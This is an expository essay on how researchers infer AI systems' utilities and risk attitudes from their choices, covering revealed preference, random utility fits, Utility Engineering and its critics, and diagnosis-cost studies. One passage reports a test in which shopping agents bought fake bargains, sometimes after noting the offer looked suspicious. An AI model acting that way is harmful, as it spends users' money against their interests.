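# Inferring an AI system's objectives from its behaviour, and deciding when behaviour should change the norm

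## One choice and four explanations

An AI system's objective is whatever its choices tend to bring about. Researchers usually write it as a utility, reward or cost function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, and try to recover that function by watching what the system chooses. Calling this an "objective" doesn't imply that the system is conscious or feels desire. The same caution applies to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) explains that the minimal version of the standard theory of choice holds only that an observer can describe people *as if* they assigned numbers to outcomes and ranked their options accordingly.

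Developers and users hold AI systems to norms, which are standards for what a system ought to choose. A norm can be a decision rule, such as choosing the option with the best average outcome, or a developer's written specification of how its models should behave. Systems often depart from these norms. A system that does so may have a different objective, hold a different belief, follow a different rule for handling risk, or have made a mistake. The remedy depends on the reason, which can be unclear even when the choice is very small.

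### A sure $40 or a coin flip for $100

Suppose an AI system can choose between $40 for certain and a fair coin flip that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails, and it takes the $40. The example comes from *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), in which the research organisation Forethought proposes training systems to choose this way.

The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. For the coin flip, that is 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50. So if the norm is to maximise expected money, the system ought to have flipped the coin, and it gave up $10 on average by refusing.

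"The system took the $40" is a descriptive claim because it reports what the system chose, while "the system ought to have flipped the coin" is a normative claim. The mismatch between them is a departure from the norm. The term does not imply blame, because the same choice could satisfy a different norm. People easily forget to say which norm they mean. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) finds no single definition of a rational agent across the field, and argues that language models can look irrational because researchers evaluate them by metrics that differ from the models' training goals.

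The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that a chooser finds exactly as good as the gamble. For this coin flip, it is $50, the expected value, if the chooser is risk-neutral, and less if the chooser is risk-averse. A system that takes the $40 looks risk-averse, with a certainty equivalent of $40 or less, but this describes the behaviour without explaining it. At least four quite different processes could have produced it.

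### Four explanations

The system may value money in a way that makes the sure sum better. An extra $40 matters more to someone with almost nothing than to someone who is comfortable. Economists represent this with a utility function that rises more and more slowly as wealth grows. Expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities, rather than of their dollar amounts. Suppose a chooser's utility is the natural logarithm of its total wealth, and it starts with $20. The sure sum leaves it with $60, and ln(60) is 4.09. The coin flip leaves it with $120 or $20, and the average of ln(120) and ln(20) is 3.89, so it takes the $40. If the same chooser starts with $1,000, it takes the gamble, which has an expected utility of 6.955, compared with 6.947 for the sure sum.

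The switch happens at a starting wealth of exactly $80. Below that, (w + 40)² is larger than w(w + 100), which is the same comparison with the logarithms removed. The coin flip's certainty equivalent is about $29 for the chooser with $20 and about $49 for the one with $1,000. Both choosers always maximise expected utility, even though the poorer one departs from expected value.

A system's beliefs can produce the same choice even if its utility function is linear. A risk-neutral system that puts its chance of receiving the $100 at p values the gamble at $100 × p, so it takes the sure $40 whenever p is below 40%. It might suspect that the coin is biased, or that whoever made the offer will not pay out. The "half chance" in the description of the problem is the observer's figure, and the choice doesn't show that the system shares it.

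Or the system might value every dollar equally and believe that the coin is fair, but combine payoffs and probabilities by some rule other than averaging. Suppose it squares the probability of the better outcome before using it as a weight. The $100 then gets a weight of 0.25, so the gamble is worth $25 and the system takes the $40. It would need at least a 63% chance of winning (the square root of 0.4) to give up the sure sum. Rules of this kind are called rank-dependent utility, because the weight on an outcome depends on where it ranks among the possible outcomes.

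The curved utility and the squared probability are different explanations, although people call both risk aversion. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) warns against confusing them, pointing out that someone who prefers a small certain payment to a small chance of a very large one may dislike the risk or may have no use for the large sum. Economic models often combine these two reasons into one parameter, and the paper acknowledges that its own tests of language models do not separate them. Forethought uses "risk-averse" for the diminishing value of resources and treats rank-dependent utility as a separate kind of risk aversion.

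Finally, the choice may be a mistake. A noisy chooser values the gamble at $50 and the sure sum at $40, and usually, but not always, takes the gamble. In the most common random utility model, the probability of taking the sure sum is 1 / (1 + e^(10/s)), where 10 is the difference in value and s is the amount of noise, both in dollars. The chooser picks the worse option less than 1% of the time when s is $2, 27% of the time when s is $10, and about 45% of the time when s is $50. Not all mistakes are random. A system that misreads $100 as $10, or favours whichever option comes first, will make the same error each time the choice repeats.

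More than one explanation can apply at once. Suppose a chooser has logarithmic utility and $100 in hand, and slightly distrusts the coin, putting heads at 45%. It takes the $40. If it thought the coin was fair, it would flip, because its wealth is above $80, the point at which a fair flip becomes the better choice. If it kept its distrust but were risk-neutral, it would also flip, because the flip's expected value of $45 is more than $40. Its departure from the norm therefore depends on both its distrust and its risk aversion, and neither can be singled out as the reason.

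### What to do about it

Someone responsible for the system would respond very differently in each case.

If the chooser has $20 and logarithmic utility, the right response is to leave it alone, because it is doing as well as it can by its own objective. Criticising it for losing $10 on average applies the wrong norm. Training it towards expected value would produce a system that turns down $40 when the money matters most.

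If the trouble is a false belief, the response is to correct the belief: let the system see the record of past flips, or evidence that the payer pays. Its choice should then change without anyone touching its objective. (It may also turn out that the system was right about the coin, in which case the observer has something to learn.)

Evidence of that kind will not change the choice of a system that squares probabilities, because the system already agrees with the observer about every fact. The observer can only argue about the rule, and could lose that argument, so in this case the norm is open to question along with the system.

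A plain error needs a fix rather than patience or argument. The fix might be a clearer prompt, less randomness in how the system produces its answers, or more training.

A developer who mistakes a false belief for a harmless preference for safety will ship a system that treats every fair coin as biased. The opposite mistake is to treat a considered attitude to risk as a bug and train it away, perhaps against the wishes of the people the system serves.

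### Inference needs an assumption about competence

Inferring an AI system's objective from its behaviour depends on an assumption about how well the system chooses, so we can't infer the objective first and leave all judgement of the choice until afterwards.

On a scale where winning nothing has utility 0 and winning $100 has utility 1, the choice implies that $40 has a utility of at least 0.5, if the system maximises expected utility and believes the coin is fair. That is more than the 0.4 it would have if utility were proportional to money, so an observer who makes these assumptions will infer that extra dollars matter less and less to the system. If the observer instead assumes that the system gives heads a 35% chance, the lower bound falls to 0.35. If the observer assumes that the system believes the coin is fair but squares the 50% probability when it weighs the bet, the bound falls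 to 0.25. Both bounds are below 0.4, so utility could still be proportional to money. If the system is noisy, a single choice sets no firm bound.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, generalise this problem. They divide an agent into a reward function, which scores outcomes, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the agent's skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. Taking the $40 fits an agent that is good at getting what it values, but it also fits an agent with exactly the opposite values that is reliably terrible at pursuing them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that even a preference for simpler explanations cannot determine which is right, so an observer must add "normative assumptions" about the reward, the planner or both, which observation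 alone cannot supply.

Maximising expected utility is both the most convenient assumption about a system's competence and one of the main norms by which people judge systems. An observer who relies on that assumption to infer from a choice what $40 is worth to the system cannot use the same choice to check whether the system obeys the norm, because the utility was inferred by assuming that the choice was correct.

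*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) assumes less. It estimates a language model's preferences together with how precisely the model acts on them, how inclined it is to repeat itself and how often it lapses. Each candidate combination of preferences and flaws assigns a probability to every move the model made. If a candidate gives an observed move a probability of 0.3, that move multiplies the candidate's likelihood by 0.3, so the most likely candidates are those that consistently gave the observed moves high probabilities. The data therefore help determine how much of the behaviour to attribute to error. The researchers still had to decide beforehand which kinds of error the model could make and what form each would take.

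### What counts as a choice

If the system is a language model, it takes the $40 by generating text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model scores every token that could come next, a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the highest scores. The same model with the same prompt can therefore take the $40 on one run and flip the coin on the next.

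This procedure closely matches the noisy chooser. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that softmax sampling is mathematically identical to a random utility model, with the scores as utilities and the temperature as the amount of noise. But the scores attach to tokens, so they may not be the model's preferences about money. A high score for the letter "A" might reflect the $40 behind it or a habit of answering "A". The paper needs a further assumption to infer preferences over outcomes from the scores.

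Researchers therefore ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models each choice ten times and recorded how often each model picked each option. Conversational models often changed their answers when the researchers reordered the options, switched from gains to losses, or asked for a different kind of explanation, while models trained in mathematical reasoning barely changed theirs.

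Mikaelson and colleagues ran a close relative of the coin flip, a 50% chance of 20 tokens (here a made-up currency) against sure amounts from 5 to 15, and asked about each amount 50 times. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent shifted by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the model saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time. The same change made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its figures measure variation, so Opus 5's larger numbers mean that it was the least stable.)

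A language model's "choice" is shorthand for how often it gives an answer under a particular prompt. If rewording the prompt changes that frequency a lot, it is unclear which wording, if any, reveals the model's objective.

### Choosing for someone else

This matters mainly because some AI systems do more than give advice. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* notes that a chatbot's output usually passes through a person before it has any effect. An agent that carries out complex actions with little supervision lacks that check, and people differ widely in how much risk they would accept.

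In the logarithmic example, a system choosing on behalf of a client should use the client's wealth in the formula. For a client with that utility function, always taking the $40 is right if the client has $20 but wrong if the client has $1,000. So the advice to leave the first chooser alone holds only if its objective matches the client's.

Some models choose differently depending on who benefits. In the 20-token gamble, Mikaelson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent was 9.1 when it chose for itself and 8.0 when it chose for a human. GPT-5.6 Sol's was 9.5 in both cases, which is the risk-neutral value on their scale. Opus 5 may be making the plausible estimate that people tend to be cautious, or it may equally be following a rule to take more care with other people's property. Both explanations fit these averages, but learning that the person enjoys gambling should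 change Opus 5's choices only if it is estimating that person's tastes.

The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев* (2026) describes a test in which Slobodan Manić, of the publication No Hacks, had nine models act as shopping agents and pick Christmas presents from invented online shops. Some catalogues contained a fake bargain with a perfect rating and a price four or five times below normal. The models bought it in 37% of those cases. The rate was 19% when the user stated no preference and 53% when the user asked for the best value for money. It was 65% when the fake was at the top of the list and 34% when it was elsewhere. No real money was spent, and the models ran without any extra checks that commercial apps may have, so these figures don't estimate how often real agents fall for fraud.

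The effect of the user's request could mean that the agents pursued a low price too literally, which would be a problem with their objectives. The effect of position looks like an error. Ignorance is a third possible explanation, but in 315 cases the model remarked that the offer looked suspicious, and in 137 of them it bought the item anyway. Telling the model that the bargain might be fake would probably not have prevented those 137 purchases.

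## Testing choices for consistency and fitting a utility function

A single choice is compatible with many objectives. A set of choices is more informative because the choices can be inconsistent with each other, in which case no utility function fits them. If they are consistent, researchers can calculate a utility function that fits them.

Economists developed both steps to study consumers. From the 1930s onwards, Paul Samuelson argued that economists should infer people's preferences from what they buy, instead of guessing how much satisfaction each good brings. A shopper who buys one basket when she could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, treats language models' answers in economic games as choices that reveal preferences in the same way.

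The experiments described below ask language models about imaginary money or imaginary events, and nothing happens to anyone as a result of the answers. Strictly speaking, the answers are therefore stated preferences, even where the researchers call them revealed.

### When no utility function fits

Suppose a system picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. To fit the first two choices, a utility function u must have u(tea) > u(coffee) > u(juice). But the third choice requires u(juice) > u(tea), so no utility function fits all three. If the system will pay $1 for each swap to a drink it prefers, someone can also lead it from juice to coffee to tea and back to juice, leaving it $3 poorer.

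Purchases allow a more demanding test because, with each one, the shopper turns down every other basket she could have afforded. On occasion t, she faces prices pₜ and buys basket xₜ. Any basket x would have cost pₜ·x at those prices. If pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·x, she could have bought x, so xₜ is at least as good for her. If pₜ·xₜ > pₜ·x, she could have bought x and had money left over, so xₜ is better. These comparisons can form chains. If Monday's basket is at least as good as Tuesday's, and Tuesday's is at least as good as Wednesday's, then Monday's is at least as good as Wednesday's.

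Under the generalized axiom of revealed preference, no purchase may contradict these chains. If a chain shows that xₜ is at least as good as xₛ, then xₛ must not have cost more than xₜ at the prices on occasion s, so pₛ·xₛ ≤ pₛ·xₜ. Otherwise the shopper chose xₛ when xₜ was cheaper, which implies that xₛ is better.

Sydney Afriat's theorem, from 1967, links this axiom to utility. For any finite list of purchases at positive prices, the axiom holds if and only if some utility function that increases with the quantity of goods fits every purchase. It is also equivalent to finding a number Uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each occasion, such that for every pair of occasions

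Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ).

Here Uₜ is the utility of the basket and λₜ is the utility of an extra dollar on that occasion. A computer can search for these numbers, and if it finds them, they define a utility function.

For example, suppose a shopper has $8 a day. Apples cost $1 and pears $2 on Monday, and the prices swap on Tuesday. She buys 2 apples and 3 pears on Monday, then 3 apples and 2 pears on Tuesday. Each basket would have cost only $7 on the day she bought the other, so Monday's choice implies that she prefers Monday's basket, and Tuesday's choice implies that she prefers Tuesday's. No utility function fits her choices because these preferences contradict each other.

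The second shopper buys 4 apples and 2 pears on Monday, then 2 apples and 4 pears on Tuesday. Each basket would have cost $10 on the other day, more than the $8 she spent, so her choices are consistent. Setting both U's to 0 and both λ's to 1 satisfies Afriat's inequalities, because 0 ≤ 0 + (10 − 8). The resulting utility function is the smaller of (apples + 2 × pears − 8) and (2 × apples + pears − 8). Another utility function, the number of apples multiplied by the number of pears, fits her purchases equally well. When choices pass the test, at least one utility function fits them, and usually many do.

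Chen and colleagues applied this kind of test to language models in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), asking GPT to divide budgets in decisions about risk, time, other people and consumption. According to Cook and colleagues' summary, GPT's choices were highly consistent, sometimes more so than those of human subjects. The result is now mainly of historical interest because developers have replaced the GPT models of 2023 several times.

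### What gambles add

A ranking of sure outcomes fixes only the order of their utilities. If a system prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit, and so do 100, 2 and 1. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that preferences among gambles can fix much more.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes that a chooser meets four conditions. It can compare any two gambles, and its preferences contain no cycles. If it ranks L above M and M above N, it considers some mixture of L and N as good as M. The fourth condition, independence, is that if it prefers L to M, it also prefers a mixture of L and any third gamble to the same mixture with M in place of L. A chooser that meets all four conditions ranks gambles by expected utility, and its utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, like a temperature scale.

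Researchers can use this to measure utility. They set the utility of nothing at 0 and of $100 at 1. Then they offer the system a choice between $40 for certain and a chance p of $100, and raise p until the system switches to the gamble. If it switches at 55%, the utility of $40 is 0.55. If it switches at 80% when the sure sum is $70, the utility of $70 is 0.8. Going from nothing to $40 is therefore worth more than twice as much to the system as going from $40 to $70.

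Philosophers call results like this representation theorems, because they state when a utility function can represent a chooser's preferences.

### Turning choice frequencies into utilities

These theorems assume that the chooser never makes a mistake, so a single careless answer can violate their conditions. Because language models' answers vary from run to run, researchers usually fit a random utility model instead.

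They start by writing a list of outcomes and asking the model to choose between two at a time, many times over. They randomise which outcome comes first, or ask every question in both orders. They then choose a formula that connects utilities to choice frequencies. The Bradley-Terry model uses the noisy chooser's formula from the coin-flip example, with utilities in place of dollar values and the amount of noise set to 1:

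P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y))).

In Thurstone's model, each outcome has a normal distribution of utilities, with mean μ and variance σ². The chooser draws a utility for each of two outcomes, x and y, and picks the outcome with the higher draw. The probability of choosing x over y is then Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

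Next, the researchers find the utilities that make the observed answers most probable. Only differences between utilities matter, so they can set one outcome's utility to zero. Finally, they check whether the fitted utilities predict the model's answers on pairs left out of the fit.

Suppose a model picks a kayak over a parrot 75% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1, so the Bradley-Terry difference in utility is ln 3, or about 1.10. Thurstone's model with both variances set to 1 gives about 0.95, in different units. If the 75% comes from 15 answers out of 20, a standard 95% confidence interval for the Bradley-Terry difference runs from about 0.1 to 2.1. With 300 out of 400, it narrows to between 0.87 and 1.32.

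Suppose the model also picks the parrot over a horse 75% of the time. The utility differences add up to 2.20, so the model should choose the kayak over the horse at odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. If the researchers held that pair out and the true rate is 60%, a single utility scale describes these choices poorly, even though it fits the first two comparisons perfectly.

The difference of 1.10 also depends on how noisy the choices are. If it came from a language model's scores at a temperature of 1, halving the temperature would raise the 75% to 90%, and doubling it would lower the 75% to 63%. The model would rank the options the same way in all three cases.

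### Utility Engineering and its critics

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used this method on 23 language models and 500 short descriptions of events, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. Each question gave two events and asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". In most experiments, the researchers ran each prompt ten times. The 500 events form 124,750 possible pairs, so an algorithm chose which to ask about, favouring pairs whose events had similar fitted utilities and few comparisons so far. The researchers then fitted a Thurstone model.

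Larger models were more consistent. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced cycles in fewer than 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted the answers of larger models more accurately. When the researchers added gambles to the list, the larger models' utilities for those gambles were closer to the weighted average of the possible outcomes' utilities, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. This held even when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, such as each candidate's chance of winning an election.

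The result that attracted the most attention was an "exchange rate" between lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve U = a ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N people from that country. They used the curves to calculate how many people from one country had the same utility as one person from another, and concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

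The logarithm makes this ratio very sensitive to differences in b. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between their b's. A rate of ten to one therefore corresponds to a d of 2.3 times a, and halving d cuts the rate to about three to one.

One critic reran part of the study with the researchers' code and argued that the models might be reporting which news they would rather hear rather than whom they would save. The critic rewrote the options so that each stated what happened to both groups. For example, in one option 600 Christians live and 500 Muslims die, and in the other the reverse happens. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini then showed much weaker preferences between religions and between nationalities.

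The paper's first author replied that the original questions were meant to be about news, and that the new wording described different states of the world, so different utilities were to be expected. He also agreed that the models don't have a single utility function. Letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one. He thinks the utilities are still meaningful but depend on how much computation the model can use to answer.

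This reply supports the finding that the answers are consistent, but it is incompatible with the most natural reading of the exchange rates. If rewording the question or allowing time to think changes the ratio substantially, ten to one describes GPT-4o's answers to only one kind of question. The paper's robustness checks don't settle whether the ratio changes. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities correlated highly across translations, typing errors, rephrased questions and different option labels, but a correlation can stay high even if all the gaps between outcomes shrink.

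Other critics objected that a model can answer hypothetical questions consistently without maximising utility. Mazeika and colleagues had also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. These questions are still hypothetical, so we need separate evidence to tell whether the models act on their fitted utilities.

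### Order effects

A model that always answers "A" will appear to have strong preferences if the researcher always lists the same option first. For example, if a kayak is always option A, the fitted utility function will rank it above everything it was compared with. Asking each question in both orders removes this false preference, because the model then picks each option half the time.

When a model has both a real preference and a habit of answering "A", the estimated preference depends on how the habit is corrected for. Suppose the model answers "A" 90% of the time when the kayak is A, and 60% of the time when the horse is A. It then chooses the kayak 90% of the time in one order and 40% in the other. Averaging these percentages gives 65%, or a utility difference of 0.62. Averaging the log odds instead gives a utility difference of 0.90, or 71%. If the habit adds a fixed amount to the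 score for "A", averaging the log odds removes it exactly, while averaging the percentages understates the preference. Mazeika and colleagues average the percentages, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* averages the log odds.

In *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o tended to choose "A" when it had no clear preference, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose "B". The researchers argue that models express indifference this way when they have to pick an option. Their evidence is that averaging over both orders of the options made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out answers. But averaging would cancel out the effect of favouring one letter whatever the cause, so the improvement doesn't show that the habit expresses indifference.

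Better evidence comes from *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, which offered twelve models a choice between two identical investments. Most chose the same label almost every time. This bias is harmless when the options are identical, but it can decide the outcome when they are close but not identical.

### Reading utilities from token scores

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested twelve models. Seven are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and inspect them, so the researchers read the scores for the tokens "A" and "B" directly instead of estimating utilities from repeated answers. At a temperature of 1, the difference between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds, so a single run gives the number that would otherwise take hundreds of answers to estimate. For the five proprietary models, the researchers mostly relied on repeated sampling.

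Each question described two investments by their expected return and standard deviation, which measures how widely the returns vary. Before fitting a utility function, the researchers checked whether the models' choices were consistent enough to treat as preferences. All twelve models preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk, and all of them eventually switched to an investment as it gradually improved. Cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, were rare. The lowest score for avoiding them was 0.857 out of 1, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. These tests are fairly easy, since a model that ignored risk and always picked the higher return would pass all of them.

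The models did worse when the researchers added a third investment that was plainly inferior to the other two. In a random utility model of this kind, adding such an option leaves the odds between the others unchanged, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for the smaller Llama 3.1. In a single comparison, these scores mean that the odds changed by factors of about 15 and 1.2, respectively.

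This makes Gemma 4 look far less stable than Llama, but its choices also respond about 38 times as strongly to a given difference in utility. Dividing each model's shift by its sensitivity gives roughly 1.8 percentage points of expected return for Gemma 4 and 4.1 for Llama. Llama's odds moved little because its choices respond only weakly to differences in utility.

The researchers then fitted the utility function V = μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. An investment with a return of 14% and a standard deviation of 40% has a higher utility than one with 10% and 30% if β is below 4/796, or about 0.005. Qwen 3 (14B), with a β of 0.003, should choose the 14% investment roughly 70% of the time once its sensitivity is included. Gemma 2, with a β of 0.008, should choose the 10% investment roughly 65% of the time. All twelve models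 had a positive β, so they were risk-averse on this task.

The models had to answer with one token and no reasoning, so these are preferences without deliberation. They are also easy to change. Further training moved the smaller Llama 3.1 close to each of two values of β that the researchers had chosen in advance. Mazeika and colleagues trained the same model on the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

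### Fairness that depends on the framing

Cook and colleagues fitted a different utility function, one that includes a concern for equality. They used the dictator game, in which player A decides what share p of a pot to offer player B. In their version B can refuse, but A then keeps everything, so offering nothing earns A the most money. For offers up to half of the pot, the value to A is

v(p) = (1 − p) − α(1 − 2p),

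where α is A's dislike of getting more than B. (A separate term covers offers above half.) Each extra 1% of the pot that A gives away costs 1% in money but reduces the penalty for inequality by 2α%. A should therefore offer half if α is more than 0.5, and nothing if it is less.

Most of the open-weight models offered close to half, but Gemma 3 always offered nothing and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered very little. The size of the pot made almost no difference. The researchers' estimates imply an α of about 1.5 for Phi 4 and 3.7 for OLMo 2. The human estimates they use for comparison are between 0.4 and 0.5 for both inequality terms.

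The framing made a large difference. As an adviser to player A, Mistral Small 3.1 recommended offering about 1% of the pot, but when it took the role of player A in the same third-person story, it offered about 44%. The researchers also rewrote the game as a currency trade, in which a trader chooses what discount to offer an institutional buyer. The payoffs were the same, but offers moved towards zero, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing.

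This may mean that the models have no stable attitude to inequality. Or they may treat the two situations as different, as many people would, since sharing a windfall with someone is not obviously the same as giving a bank a discount. A utility function defined only over money has to treat them as the same problem, but one that includes the social setting does not. The result of a consistency test therefore depends on which situations the researcher counts as the same.

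Some models may also have misunderstood the game. Phi 4 justified offering 40% by saying that offers of 40–50% "are commonly accepted". Acceptance matters in the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but here a refusal would have given Phi 4 the whole pot. Such a mistaken belief can inflate the estimate of α, and distinguishing it from a preference requires estimating both beliefs and preferences.

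Cook and colleagues also had models play an unemployed worker who receives a benefit every day and decides whether to accept a permanent job at a stated wage. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted a wage lower than the benefit. No level of patience can justify that, because the worker could do better by staying unemployed forever.

### Does an "as if" description explain anything?

A fitted utility function describes a system that chooses *as if* it were maximising that function. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that we learn little from this description about what produces the choices. They point out that we can represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller even though it isn't one.

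Meacham and Weisberg also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences, meaning his dispositions to act, stay the same. He now wants to endanger Irene Adler but still acts in ways that keep her safe. A representation theorem still assigns him his old beliefs and utilities, because preferences are its only input. They argue that anyone who objects that no real mind could work like this is adding an assumption about how beliefs and desires produce action, which the theorem does not provide.

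A common reply is that fitted utilities only need to predict choices that were not used in the fit. An economist doesn't need to know what a shopper is thinking to forecast sales, and a developer may only want to know which investment a model will pick. Meacham and Weisberg observe that people who take this view still need to provide empirical evidence that the description works.

The reply is convincing for questions similar to those used to fit the utility function. It is weaker when the setting changes, because the cause of the choices then matters. A model with an aversion to inequality and a model that repeats material about the dictator game from its training data may make the same offers in that game, but behave differently when the game is presented as a currency trade.

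Mazeika and colleagues therefore trained simple formulas to predict utilities from a model's internal activity. In larger models, these formulas did nearly as well as the utilities fitted to the choices themselves. This shows that the internal activity contains information about the utilities, but not that the model uses it to choose.

Cook and colleagues measured how a model's internal activity differed between prompts that called it "a rationally optimizing agent" and prompts that called it "a fair and equitable agent", then added that difference to the model's activity while it played the dictator game. Steering in one direction moved offers towards zero, and steering in the other moved them towards half. At extreme strengths, even Gemma 3 moved towards equal splits. The activity they changed does affect the offers, but it could reflect an association with the word "fair" rather than a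 calculation of v(p).

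## Separating aims from beliefs and from mistakes

Phi 4's apparent misunderstanding of the dictator game shows how a mistaken belief can look like a dislike of inequality. Researchers have two main ways to tell such explanations apart. They can ask the AI for its beliefs in a separate conversation, then treat those beliefs as given when inferring its objective from its choices. They can also include specific kinds of mistake in the statistical model and estimate them together with the objective.

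### Why one diagnosis fits many objectives

Suppose a model has to diagnose a patient as ill or healthy, and it puts the probability of illness at p. A false positive (diagnosing illness in a healthy patient) costs c_FP, a false negative (missing an illness) costs c_FN, and a correct diagnosis costs nothing. If the model diagnoses illness, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. If it diagnoses health, its expected cost is p × c_FN. To minimise expected cost, it should diagnose illness when

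(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN,

which is the same as

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%. The same arithmetic applies outside medicine. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) rewrites a single threshold as several kinds of decision, including whether to buy insurance. A premium of 100 to cover a loss of 500, for example, is worth paying if the loss is more than 20% likely.

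An observer who sees only the diagnosis can't infer the costs. Suppose the model diagnoses illness. If it assigned illness a probability of 30%, the cost of a missed illness (c_FN) must be at least 2.3 times the cost of a false alarm (c_FP). At 10%, c_FN must be at least 9 times c_FP. At 60%, c_FN could be somewhat lower than c_FP.

Seeing more diagnoses doesn't necessarily help separate a model's aims from its beliefs. Under the rule above, a model diagnoses illness whenever the odds of illness, p / (1 − p), multiplied by c_FN / c_FP, exceed 1. Suppose one model gives every patient twice the odds of illness that another does, but its c_FN / c_FP is half as large because it considers missed illnesses less serious relative to false alarms. If both apply the rule without mistakes, they will give every patient the same diagnosis.

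### Asking for the probability and the decision separately

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by asking language models for a probability as well as a decision. They described each patient in ordinary sentences. In one conversation, the model stated the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it said whether it could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. The researchers used these last two answers to classify each decision as a diagnosis of illness, a diagnosis of health or a deferral. They kept the conversations separate so that the model could not adjust one answer to fit the other.

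They tested GPT-5 at its minimal and high reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four tasks. Two used real data from electrocardiogram records for structural heart disease and a US health survey for diabetes. The other two, on fever and colic in children, used networks of conditional probabilities that clinicians specified.

Deferring has its own penalty, c_defer, so there are two thresholds instead of one. If c_FP is 1, c_FN is 4 and c_defer is 0.5, the model should diagnose health when p is below 12.5%, diagnose illness when p is above 50%, and defer in between. If c_defer were above 0.8, the model should never defer, and the single threshold of 20% would apply again.

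The researchers allowed for noise with a random utility model. Write L(a) for the expected cost of decision a, calculated from the probability that the model stated. The probability of choosing a is then

e^(−L(a)/β) / Σ e^(−L(a′)/β),

where the sum covers all three decisions and β is the amount of noise. With the costs above and p at 30%, the expected costs are 0.7 for diagnosing illness, 1.2 for diagnosing health and 0.5 for deferring. If β is 1, the model defers 43% of the time, diagnoses illness 35% of the time and diagnoses health 21% of the time. If β is 0.1, it defers 88% of the time and almost never diagnoses health. The fitted costs are those that make the whole set of observed decisions most probable.

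This procedure can estimate only the ratios between costs. The formula depends on L(a)/β, so costs of 10, 40 and 5 with β at 1 produce the same choices as costs of 1, 4 and 0.5 with β at 0.1. Yamin and colleagues therefore set β to 1 and report c_FN / c_FP and c_defer / c_FP.

### Fitted costs and self-reported costs

The researchers also asked each model directly what losses it assigned to the possible outcomes, once for the condition in general and once for particular patients. They then calculated how often the model's decisions minimised expected loss, given its stated probability and each set of losses.

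| Model | Self-reported, general | Self-reported, per patient | Fitted to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Minimal | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5 High | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to suit these decisions. A model that makes the same decision for nearly every patient can also produce a high match rate, and several models almost always deferred on some tasks. GPT-5 Minimal's diabetes decisions matched its fitted costs 98.6% of the time and its self-reported costs 0%. But the gap doesn't depend on that task, since without it the model's averages would be about 77% and 32%.

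Llama is an exception, because on three of the four tasks the costs it reported for particular patients matched its decisions better than the fitted costs did. The fitted costs were slightly ahead overall only on diabetes. The reported costs can match better because the fit maximises the probability of the decisions rather than the number of exact matches.

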